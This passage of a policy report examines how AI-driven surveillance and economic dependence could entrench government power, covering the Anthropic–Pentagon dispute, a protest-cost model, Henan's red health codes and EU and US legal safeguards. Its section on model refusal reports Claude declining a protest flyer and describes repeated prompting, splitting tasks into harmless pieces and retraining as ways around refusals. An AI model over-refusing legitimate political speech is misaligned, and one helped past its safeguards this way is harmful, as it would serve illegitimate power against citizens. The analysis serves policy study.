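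The democratic argument is weaker when the law is out of date. Congress wrote most of the rules on surveillance before software could turn purchased records into a file on everyone, so "lawful" can include practices that no legislature considered. The executive also makes the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret. The argument mainly supports the Department's right to buy from somebody else, which Anthropic accepted and offered to help with. It gives much weaker support to Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, including business unrelated to the military.

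### Why the Department could manage without Anthropic

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff, and Anthropic published an apology from him after the message leaked. If the prohibition's definition of surveillance leaves out records that agencies buy, it doesn't cover the practice that worried Amodei most.

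MeriTalk reported that by June the Department was about two thirds through replacing Anthropic and was putting OpenAI and Google models on its classified networks. At the end of August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the military's AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth had ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI, Google and xAI presumably accepted one.

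A company's refusal has less effect than a strike because a willing competitor can take over all of its work. If half the workers in a factory walk out, the other half can't do twice as much, but an AI company can run as many copies of its model as a customer wants, as long as there are enough chips. Suppose five companies could each do a job for the government, and each has a 70% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the government has about an 83% chance of finding a supplier even though each company would probably refuse.

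Anthropic's refusal did make things harder for the government, because the Department needed months to replace Claude and the public learned what the dispute was about. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They may have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because an AI company that loses its best engineers can fall behind, and engineers at several companies can refuse the same project. They will have less leverage if AI takes over more of their work.

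But refusing could also cost Anthropic contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to evidence it presented in court. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The companies could protect one another by all refusing, but any that accepted the demands would win the others' contracts.

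### Models that refuse

Contracts are a weak way to limit what a government does with AI. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude or stop it from breaking the terms. The version for national security customers records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring system can't block anything. If the model itself refused requests that broke the terms, the limits would not depend on Anthropic detecting and stopping violations.

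In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The constitution says that people who grabbed power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing their work. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such people need, and to refuse to help them, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If this worked, a ruler who replaced reluctant officials with Claude would still face refusals.

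A model has some advantages over a clerk in refusing orders. It has no family or pension to threaten. Its copies have all had the same training, so if one reliably refuses an order, the others probably will too, without having to coordinate.

However, a ruler can ask a model the same thing repeatedly. If it refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Those attempts might cost a few dollars. A clerk would remember the earlier requests and might tell someone about them, whereas a model usually has no record of other conversations unless someone has set it up to keep one.

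A ruler can also break an illegitimate project into tasks that look harmless. Summarising a cardinal's speeches is ordinary research, and only someone who sees the finished dossier and knows who ordered it has much reason to object. Claude helped with such dossiers in the Chinese and Malian cases described earlier. In the Chinese cases, Anthropic intervened after looking at the accounts from outside.

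The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and the Department had its own versions of Claude. Anthropic can change what a model refuses, too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The agency had a good reason to ask, but a government with bad intentions could demand the same kind of help or retrain an open-weight model instead.

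The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a legal obstacle to training models to refuse illegitimate orders. If a supplier "manipulates" a product by building in limits that "deny" some of its functions, whatever the motive, then such training could itself count as a supply chain risk. ABC News reported that the majority considered Claude's built-in restrictions as well as the contract dispute.

### Who decides what is illegitimate

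Someone has to define illegitimate power before a model can refuse to support it. Anthropic's constitution suggests asking whether a person is gaining power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. These questions are sensible, but a private company chose them, and the model has to answer them with little more than what the user tells it.

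The dispute over Claude shows how hard this can be. Judges in two courts spent months on the same events, with lawyers on both sides and hundreds of pages of evidence. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that it had lawfully excluded an unsuitable supplier. They applied different laws, but they also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated. A model asked to help draft the designation would have had to decide within seconds whether to do so.

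Models can also refuse the wrong people. The Oversight Board found that Claude Sonnet 4 would not write a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, although protest is one way citizens hold a ruler to account. A model that avoids anything politically risky could obstruct the opposition more often than the government, because a government can usually describe its actions as routine administration.

Model refusal is therefore most likely to help in flagrant cases, such as an order to falsify an election result or plan an attack on a parliament. It is less likely to stop an agency from buying location data, ranking protesters by risk or cutting off a benefit payment, since each can be legal and has innocent uses. It also gives little protection against whoever controls the model's training. East Germany's leaders would have had to rely on thousands of armed men to stop the march in Leipzig. The head of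 an AI company might need only a few engineers to make a model obedient, and the change would reach every copy.

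## How surveillance and dependence reinforce each other

A government with obedient officials and software still has to deter ordinary people from protesting. Surveillance lets it find out who took part in a protest, and control over jobs, payments or permits lets it punish them. Neither is much of a deterrent alone. A protester has little to fear from a camera that recognises her face if nobody can punish her afterwards, and the threat of losing her job won't stop her if she expects nobody to find out that she went.

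### The expected cost of a protest

A simple model shows how the two combine. It is only an illustration, with made-up figures. Suppose a person protests if the benefit she expects is greater than

q × L,

where q is the chance that the authorities identify her and L is the value of what they can then take away. The benefit includes any satisfaction she gets from taking part, as well as the change she hopes for. Here q is her visibility, and L is largely her dependence.

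| Chance of identification | She could lose $5,000 | She could lose $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 | $1,000 |
| 40% | $2,000 | $20,000 |

At first the expected cost is 2% of $5,000, or $100. If the city installs face recognition and q rises to 40%, the cost rises to $2,000. If q stays at 2% but her wages, flat and bank account all come to depend on one company, and she could lose $50,000, the cost is $1,000. If both happen, it is $20,000. If she values the protest at $3,000, she will go in the first three cases and stay home in the fourth.

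The two changes add $1,900 and $900 to the cost separately, but $19,900 together. A city council that considers only the cameras and a ministry that considers only the payment system could each conclude that its own project hardly affects protest, and each would be right until the other project went ahead.

Movements usually need people to turn up more than once, which makes the chance of being identified at each demonstration matter even more. If that chance is 2%, and independent each time, someone who attends ten demonstrations has an 18% chance that the police identify her at least once. If it is 40%, she has a chance of over 99%. The police can also keep the footage and search it again years later with better software.

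The model assumes that whoever identifies her can also take away the $50,000. If the police have the footage but only one employer in ten will sack a worker at their request, her expected cost falls from $20,000 to about $2,000. A government therefore gains a lot by connecting the list of its opponents to the systems that provide their income.

In 2004, Venezuela's government distributed the names of several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez from office. It sent them throughout the bureaucracy in a fairly simple, easy-to-use program called Maisanta. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) cites research which found that these voters' earnings then fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The losses may have been limited because many Venezuelans worked for employers who had no reason to consult the list.

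The model treats the benefit of protest as fixed, but people who see the state punish a neighbour may become angrier and value protest more. It also covers only penalties that require the state to identify the person it punishes, so it leaves out violence like that in Iran, where men fired on crowds without needing to know whom they were shooting.

### What changes when people lose their jobs

Automation can make people harder to govern, because the threat of being fired doesn't deter someone who has already lost her job. Suppose a clerk who protests has a 40% chance of being punished, which would mean $45,000 in lost earnings and $5,000 in fines. Her expected cost is $20,000. If her employer then replaces her with software and she finds no other work, she risks only the fines, and her expected cost falls to $2,000.

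If the government replaces her wages with $30,000 a year that it can stop whenever it likes, she risks $35,000, and the expected cost of protesting goes back up to $14,000. If the law guarantees the same payments whatever she does, and she trusts the courts to enforce it, the cost stays at $2,000. Displacement therefore helps a ruler to deter protest only if the income that replaces wages is conditional on not protesting. The condition doesn't have to be in writing. It would be enough if people noticed that the payment agency tended to suspend protesters' accounts "for review". By contrast, the cisterns in Brazil made poor households less dependent on politicians' favour by giving them a way to store their own water.

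A clerk without a job also has more time and more to complain about, which is why the condition for revolution given earlier becomes easier to meet as workers' share of income falls. She may be less afraid of the government as a result, but she can no longer strike, so her protest may achieve less and worry the government less.

Research mostly suggests that losing earnings makes people more politically active. Barros and Schmeißer (2024), in *Job Loss and Political Entry*, linked records of party members and local candidates in Brazil to records of everyone in formal employment. They compared people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers at other firms who kept theirs. Job loss made people over 12% more likely to join a party. It also made them 6% more likely to run for local office at the first election afterwards, and up to 28% more likely at the next two.

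Unemployment benefits in Brazil did not make people withdraw from politics. Workers could claim them only if at least 16 months had passed since their last layoff, so Barros and Schmeißer compared people on either side of that limit. Among the better educated, eligibility raised party membership by 6.2% and candidacies by 13%, probably because the benefits gave them time. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of income, since these payments followed a rule and did not depend on anyone's politics.

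However, people can join a party without opposing the government, and parties in power gained members as well as parties in opposition. Winning parties in Brazil often reward their members with public jobs, and candidacies rose most where local councillors earned more. Some of the people who lost their jobs may have entered politics to find work, which would make them more dependent on politicians.

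Protest also seems to increase when people are worse off. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) found that the spread of mobile phones across Africa between 1998 and 2012 helped people organise protests, but only during economic downturns, when people had more grievances and gave up less by taking part. Emotion probably matters as well as calculation. According to *The forces behind social unrest*, unemployment and deaths during the covid pandemic caused emotional stress, and this stress, unlike pessimism about the economy, was associated with more protest.

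The evidence on voting is less clear. Studies that Barros and Schmeißer review have found higher turnout where local unemployment rises, lower turnout among people who lose their own jobs, and no effect from changes in income. None of this research covers people who expect never to work again, or who expect the state to identify them if they protest. But it does make it hard to argue that losing wages is enough to make people passive.

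### How higher stakes break up a crowd

Higher stakes also make people wait for more people to act before they join in. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter called the number of others a person waits for that person's threshold. In his imaginary crowd of 100, described earlier, changing one person's threshold from 1 to 2 stopped the riot after one broken window. The two crowds differ by only one person, but a newspaper would report a mob of radicals if the riot spread and a lone troublemaker if it didn't.

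Thresholds are connected to q × L because, as Granovetter points out, each person's chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Suppose the police can punish only ten people, however many turn up. In a crowd of n people, q is 10/n, so someone who values the protest at B joins when

B > (10 / n) × L, or n > 10 × L / B.

If she values the protest at $500 and could lose $5,000, she will join a crowd of more than 100. If she could lose $50,000, she will wait for a crowd of more than 1,000. Her threshold is ten times as high, even though the police are no better at catching people. In Granovetter's crowd, doubling what everyone could lose would double every threshold. The person who used to wait for one other would now wait for two, so the riot would stop after the first person broke a window.

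With the automatic penalties mentioned earlier, q might stay at 40% in a crowd of any size. People could still prefer a large crowd because it would be more likely to win, but it would no longer be safer than a small one.

Real crowds are probably less fragile than Granovetter's, whose members never act too early or hang back too long. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who behave a little unpredictably. The chance that a person takes part in a given round is

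1 / (1 + e^(0.2 × (T − A))),

where T is her threshold and A is the percentage of the crowd already taking part. On average, people depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time. The researchers tried this on crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25, spread out in a way that Granovetter had found especially hard to predict. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds joined in almost completely and the rest fizzled out. With a little unpredictability, everyone joined within 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody stepped forward and filled the gap. Crowds of 1,000 needed only ten rounds, while the outcome in groups of ten remained very uncertain.

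If these simulations are a fair guide, arresting one organiser can stop a small group but is much less likely to stop a large one, which can make up for a few missing organisers. Even a large group has more difficulty overcoming an increase in what everyone could lose. By the same formula, a person with a threshold of 25 has about a 1 in 150 chance of joining in a round when nobody else has joined. If what she could lose doubles, and her threshold rises to 50, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

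In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong uses a theoretical model to argue that people fear a well-informed government because they expect it to repress more, but that surveillance can also give them a chance to coordinate. Something like this may have happened in Henan in 2022, when more than a thousand bank customers found that the authorities had marked them all in the same way.

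### The red health codes in Henan

Small rural banks in Henan had attracted customers from all over China through online platforms by offering high interest rates. In April 2022 four of the banks stopped paying out, and in late May hundreds of customers protested outside the banking regulator's office in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, according to CNN. They planned to return on 13 June.

To enter most public places, people had to show a green health code and scan a code at the door, which recorded their visit. The same system therefore identified people, recorded where they went and controlled whether they could go in. Officials could turn it against the protesters without AI, because they needed only a list of the banks' customers and somebody who could change the colour of their health codes.

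Wang Qiong, who had lost access to 2.3 million yuan (about $340,000), registered on 11 June to travel to Henan, and her health code turned red. She told Tham (2022), in *China bank protest stopped by health codes turning red, depositors say*, that the police had her details from a protest in April. Three customers said they knew people with no connection to the banks who had registered for the same journey and whose codes stayed green. AP's *Residents say China used health tracker for crowd control* (2022) reports that another customer's code turned red after she scanned a photograph of one of Zhengzhou's codes that someone had shared in a chat group. She never went to the city, so an infection could not explain the change.

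Some customers reached Zhengzhou. Police questioned a woman named Ai at her hotel, and she told them she had come to withdraw her money. Her health code soon turned red, although she had tested negative in the previous 48 hours, and a pandemic worker took her to a quarantine hotel. The authorities later put dozens of customers on trains home, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had believed the codes. One man's code turned green a few hours after the police made him leave the city.

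In the model's terms, q was close to 100% for anyone on the list, and L included travel, work and, for one father, perhaps his child's place at school. People were also penalized before the protest, for planning to go.

The scheme became public within days because customers compared their codes in chat groups and talked to journalists. A social media account run by the main Communist Party newspaper demanded that someone be held responsible. On 22 June the city's disciplinary authorities announced that 1,317 customers had received red codes, 446 in Zhengzhou and 871 elsewhere. They blamed two officials in the city's epidemic command centre, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, for ordering the codes without authorisation. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, Feng lost his posts and Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion. Three people who had carried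 out the order, including a manager at a city data company, received demerits.

The penalties were internal, and the announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the customers' details, as Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* pointed out. The penalties also seem to have had limited effect, since Sixth Tone reported in July that customers' codes were turning red again.

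The codes did not end the protests either. On 10 July hundreds of customers gathered outside a branch of the central bank in Zhengzhou, and the protest broke up only after police forced them onto buses and men in plain clothes beat them. The next day the regulator promised to start repaying people with deposits of up to 50,000 yuan, about $7,400, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China banks to repay some customers after mass protests* (2022). People who had lost their life savings had so much to gain from protesting that even serious risks didn't deter all of them.

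The case was unusually easy to expose for several reasons. A red code was impossible to miss and, for someone who had stayed at home and tested negative, obviously false. Everyone in China had a code, so people who had never heard of the banks could imagine the same thing happening to them. The central government also needed the public to trust the codes. Finally, 1,317 red codes among customers of the same few banks were too many to be a mistake. A single red code was harder to prove deliberate, as with the activist Xie Yang, whose code turned red in November 2021 as he planned a visit that the police had warned him against, according to AsiaNews (2022). A driver whose app offered her fewer trips after a protest would have even less evidence to show a journalist, because she could not see what the app offered other drivers.

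### Whether surveillance replaces benefits

The authorities in Henan used both punishment and money. As mentioned earlier, Xu argues that surveillance lets a ruler rely more on punishment. Spending on a new clinic, for example, can keep mildly unhappy people from joining committed opponents, but a ruler who can identify and arrest those opponents has less reason to pay for one.

Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, stations and internet cafés. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had completed this phase by 2005. Xu compared how spending changed up to 2007 in their counties and in counties whose prefectures finished later.

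Counties with the finished system spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the estimation method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture still grew, but more slowly than in other counties. There was no clear difference in education spending.

Xu argues that the cost of policing doesn't fully explain why counties spent less on other things, because the shortfall was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending. That figure includes education, where the difference could easily be due to chance. Without education, the shortfall is still about 40% larger, which supports the argument.

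A later phase put street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Each of these counties then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, when the average across all counties was 0.13. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or people may have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

The evidence that the cameras led to fewer benefits is weaker. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but no significant difference in welfare centres or school pupils. They also harvested less grain, which Xu treats as a sign of lower spending on farming, but harvests might also fall if a county was turning farmland into suburbs.

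Xu's spending results cover only the two years after the first phase, when the system contained little that anyone would now call AI. Xu also identified the early prefectures from awards that the security ministry gave their police for good work on the project, and award-winning police may get bigger budgets anyway. When Xu compared them with counties whose spending had previously followed a similar path, the increase in security spending was still 6.9%. The study gives fairly good evidence that surveillance led local governments to spend more on repression, and some evidence that they then did less to win people over.

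The theory may not apply to a state made rich by AI, because Xu limits it to dictatorships without a large income from natural resources. A rich government would not have to choose between spending on clinics and spending on arrests. It could pay everyone generous benefits and withdraw them from people its software identified, which would raise L at very little cost.

### Whether such an order could be reversed

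People who wanted to dismantle a system like this would face the same risks as any other protester. 80,000 Hours suggests that it could therefore last much longer than earlier dictatorships. If machines did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would be ineffective. AI systems could keep governing by a ruler's values after the ruler died. A government that dominated the whole world would also have no foreign enemies to overthrow it. Xu adds that rulers with good surveillance rely less on the army, so the army is less likely to overthrow them.

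No government comes close to meeting all these conditions. China still needs hundreds of millions of workers and has powerful rivals abroad. A ruler who wanted AI to preserve his values would also have to trust it to obey after his death, when he could no longer correct it. 80,000 Hours itself notes that people who doubt that AI will obey them may hesitate to use it to seize power. Permanent control is therefore speculative, but control for several decades has a precedent in East Germany, whose rulers kept power for forty years using paper files.

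Rivalry among the powerful is probably the best protection in the near future, because today's elites are far better able than ordinary citizens to resist a takeover by one small group. In Henan, criticism from the party's own newspaper helped bring down the officials who had misused the codes. But the central authorities were defending their health system, not the right to protest. Rivals at the top may well prefer sharing or capturing a surveillance system to switching it off.

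Abundance would make people freer only if they owned enough of it outright. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that AI could make most people richer than the richest are today, and that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to silence critics. Life under such rulers might be pleasant, but people would have no way to remove them if that changed. Wealth that the government can withdraw also gives people more to lose by protesting. If someone receives $200,000 a year from the government, and going to a protest carries a 40% chance of losing that income for a year, the expected cost of going is $80,000.

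Citizens could also use AI to work out what was happening to them and to organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments often have the advantage at first, because advanced surveillance is expensive and needs central coordination, but that citizens gradually learn how it works and get better tools of their own. This is plausible if people can run those tools privately, but less so if they can reach AI only through a company or state body that can read their questions and close their accounts.

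Rulers can also be mistaken about how safe they are. People who feign loyalty out of fear, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification", mislead the government as well as one another. A quiet population may contain many people who would protest if a few more did so first, and protest can then spread very quickly, as it did in East Germany. AI that read everyone's messages might give a ruler earlier warning, but frightened people don't always write down what they think.

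Even a sudden, enormous protest succeeds only if the government gives way or its armed forces refuse to attack, as they did in Leipzig. People therefore have the best chance of reversing such a concentration of power while the government still needs human beings to defend it.

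## Laws and designs meant to limit this power

Governments still need people to carry out their orders, so there is time to make such a concentration of power less likely. Some proposals would make people harder to track, give them an alternative when a provider cuts them off, or provide an income that doesn't depend on having a job. These protections are of little use unless they keep working when someone powerful wants them gone, and many rely on governments to restrain themselves.

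### European limits on scoring and face recognition

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI. The bans took effect in February 2025, and regulators can fine a company that violates one up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on social scoring applies to companies and public authorities. They may not use AI to rate people on their behaviour or character over time and then treat them badly in an unrelated part of life, or far more harshly than the behaviour deserves. A city could not, for example, refuse someone a council flat because software had given her a low score for attending protests. A bank can still score borrowers on how they handled earlier loans.

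The Act covers only AI, so it would not apply to systems as simple as Robodebt or the health codes in Henan. Other laws, such as data protection laws, would have to deal with cases like these.

The Act also bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find people suspected of certain serious crimes listed in the Act. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency the police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours.

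The exceptions reflect the best argument for the technology. If someone has kidnapped a child, most people would want the police to search every camera in the city at once. But the city has to install the cameras and software beforehand, and then only the rules keep the police from searching for someone else.

The Act's rules on searching recordings afterwards are also less strict, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The police could not scan the pipeline demonstration live for known activists, but they could search the footage the next day for someone who had broken a window. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security, so a government has a reason to describe its opponents as a security threat.

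In 2025 Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed the police to use face recognition to identify and fine people who attended a banned one. Attending a banned march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, so critics argued that identifying marchers this way would be illegal. In June more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and the police later announced that they would not fine the marchers, probably more because of the crowd's size than because of the Act.

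### Warrants for Americans' data

American agencies say they don't need a warrant for records they buy. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped them from buying records they otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. *Tell Congress*, a petition by the watchdog group POGO, still calls for such a law.

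A warrant requirement would bring back some of the staffing limits that AI removes, because an officer would have to persuade a judge, for each person, that there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime in the records. If each application took five hours of officials' time, applications for a million people would take five million hours, or a year's work for about 2,500 officials. By the earlier estimate, a language model could read the same people's messages for about $1,000 a day.

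In late 2026 Congress was mainly debating a different warrant requirement, for searches of messages collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. It had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. On 12 November more than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress asking it to require a warrant for these searches and to stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to get. Congress could easily pass one of these reforms without the other.

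Officials defend Section 702 as protection against attack. They warned Congress that delay in restoring it would endanger the lives of Americans at home and troops abroad. The government says over 60% of the President's Daily Brief relies on information collected under Section 702. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, argued in 2023 that a warrant requirement would amount to "a de facto ban" on searching for Americans, because agents often search to find out whether there is a plot, before they have enough evidence to satisfy a judge.

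The case for collecting foreigners' messages is stronger than the case for searching them without a warrant for information about Americans. In 2023 the government's privacy watchdog found that the agencies had not shown that these searches were nearly as valuable as the programme overall, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). The FBI's searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, or about 20 a day, so the courts could probably handle the applications. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which the group supports, would let agents search without a warrant in an emergency. But this doesn't fully answer Wray's objection, because some useful searches would be neither urgent nor backed by enough evidence for a warrant.

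Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, the first time Congress had let it lapse. Collection continued because a court had approved it for a year in March, and that approval remains valid after the law expires. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to renew the programme through the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform it, took office. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that senior Democrats also supported an early renewal. As of 18 November, it was still undecided whether the bill would include the renewal.

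Even with a warrant requirement, American agencies could go on watching foreigners as before. They could also easily break the requirement unnoticed, since people rarely learn that someone has searched their messages. The privacy watchdog that might have checked for violations can no longer issue critical reports because the government has gutted it.

### A human decision before a driver loses her account

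About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires that a human make any decision to close a driver's account. The company must give the driver written reasons by the day the closure takes effect and answer any request for a review in writing within two weeks. If the company has violated the driver's rights, it must correct the decision or, where that is impossible, compensate the driver.

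Several other rules reduce the company's power over her. If it controls her work, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. She can have her ratings sent to a competitor so she doesn't have to start without a record, though the competitor can ignore them. The company may not collect data about her when she isn't working, infer her political opinions, or predict whether she will join a union. It must give workers a private way to contact one another, which would help them combine, as Emerson described.

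This last group of rules addresses a real problem. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully penalised couriers for missing shifts, even when they were ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A company can punish strikers by offering them fewer shifts, without dismissing anyone.

Human review could also correct many mistakes. In Human Rights Watch's Texas survey, nearly a third of workers said software had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. But review only helps if the reviewer has time to think. An employee who must decide 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably approve most of what the software suggests. The Directive requires enough trained staff with the authority to overrule the software,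 and protects them from dismissal for doing so. Without inspections, these requirements could become what Sania and colleagues call "symbolic safeguards", accountability procedures that nobody seriously enforces.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. Just before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported that unions feared some governments would use the new laws to weaken existing protections,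 which the Directive forbids.

The Commission can take countries that are late in implementing a directive to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a different directive, which protects whistleblowers. A government that wants to please a large platform might consider a fine of that size worth paying.

Companies have also found ways around such laws. Spain made food couriers employees in 2021, but Glovo, the largest delivery company there, kept hiring them as self-employed contractors, according to EUobserver. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* describes a platform that made cosmetic changes and paid no penalties in the law's first year. In late 2024, Glovo announced that it would employ its couriers, and the Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from the company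 in contributions and fines.

In Germany, many couriers work for subcontractors. The Directive requires countries to give them the same protection as those who work directly for a platform, but Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, favour making platforms hire them directly, which the upper house of the German parliament has also suggested. Another gap affects workers who really are self-employed. Some may count as "business users" under an earlier EU law, and would then have to rely on that law's complaint procedures instead of the Directive's new right to a review.

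Data protection law already prohibits many fully automated decisions about people. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator used it to fine Uber nearly €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has stopped the practice but has appealed, and that three earlier Dutch fines against it are also unresolved. So the law can change what a powerful company does, but this fine came eight years after the earliest deactivations it covered, and the money doesn't go to the drivers.

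### Making it easier to leave a platform

The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law, tries to reduce dependence on the largest technology companies, such as Apple, Alphabet and Meta. It gives users of their main services free, continuous access to their own data and lets them pass it to a competitor, which is called portability. Interoperability goes further by letting people on different services communicate. Meta must let other messaging companies connect to WhatsApp if they ask, while keeping messages encrypted.

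Interoperability probably matters more for messaging. Many Russians kept Telegram because their friends and work groups were there, and a copy of their old messages would not have brought those people to another app. In November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to exchange messages with users of two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, which are better known for privacy, had earlier said they did not want to connect. The Act doesn't require social networks to connect, so someone who leaves Instagram still loses touch with people who stay.

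The Act also requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. If Apple removed an app like ICEBlock from its own store there, the developer could try another. But Apple still checks apps before they can run, so it could remain an obstacle. The Act can do even less about a government that blocks every version of an app.

Marciniak points out that different AI models can rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. A newspaper that switched from one chatbot to another would gain little independence if the same cloud company could shut down both. Marciniak argues that competition law has to be combined with public research capacity and effective ways for people to challenge decisions.

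Open-weight models offer more protection against being cut off, but their developers can stop releasing new ones. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that openness is enough, because the best closed models may stay ahead and because profiting from an open model takes capital.

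People who oppose releasing the weights of the most capable models argue that anyone could remove the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks or to help make biological weapons, and that nobody could undo the release. The same problem applies to surveillance, because open weights make secret police as well as citizens less dependent on AI companies.

### Income that is hard to take away

If AI replaces most workers, they will need another source of income, which will affect how freely they can oppose the government. They could receive conditional benefits, an unconditional payment made to everyone, or returns on capital they own.

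| Source of income | Who could stop one person's income | Who could stop everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional benefit | An official, or software that checks the conditions | The government or parliament |
| Unconditional payment | Nobody legally, but whoever runs the payment system could still do it | Parliament, by changing the law or the budget |
| Shares in the person's own name | A court, or a government with power to freeze accounts | A government that seizes the shares or taxes away the returns |

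Conditions on public benefits can serve good purposes, such as helping the poorest first when money is limited or requiring people who can work to look for a job. But whoever decides whether a person meets the conditions can abuse that power. *Conditionality and Coercion* (Isabela Mares and Lauren Young, 2019) describes how some mayors in rural Hungary used access to a public works programme to pressure voters.

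An unconditional payment removes that decision, so people would risk much less by protesting. Everyone would still depend on the same budget, though. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but the state constitution protects only the fund's capital, not the payments. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that it had to compete with other spending in the annual budget.

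Alaska's experience is still fairly encouraging, because the cut applied to everyone. A government would find it much harder to punish a few critics by cutting a payment that goes to the whole population, and everyone would share a reason to object. But Alaska's payment is small, and the state funds it from oil wealth and investments. Paying every American adult $30,000 a year would cost about $8 trillion, more than the federal government collected in taxes in 2025.

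Owning capital would give people an income that doesn't depend on next year's government budget. But at a 4% return, each person would need $750,000 of capital to receive $30,000 a year. Providing this for every American adult would take about $200 trillion, more than the net worth of all American households in 2025. Ownership on this scale would be possible only if AI made the economy far more valuable, and governments would have to arrange it before the gains went to a few owners.

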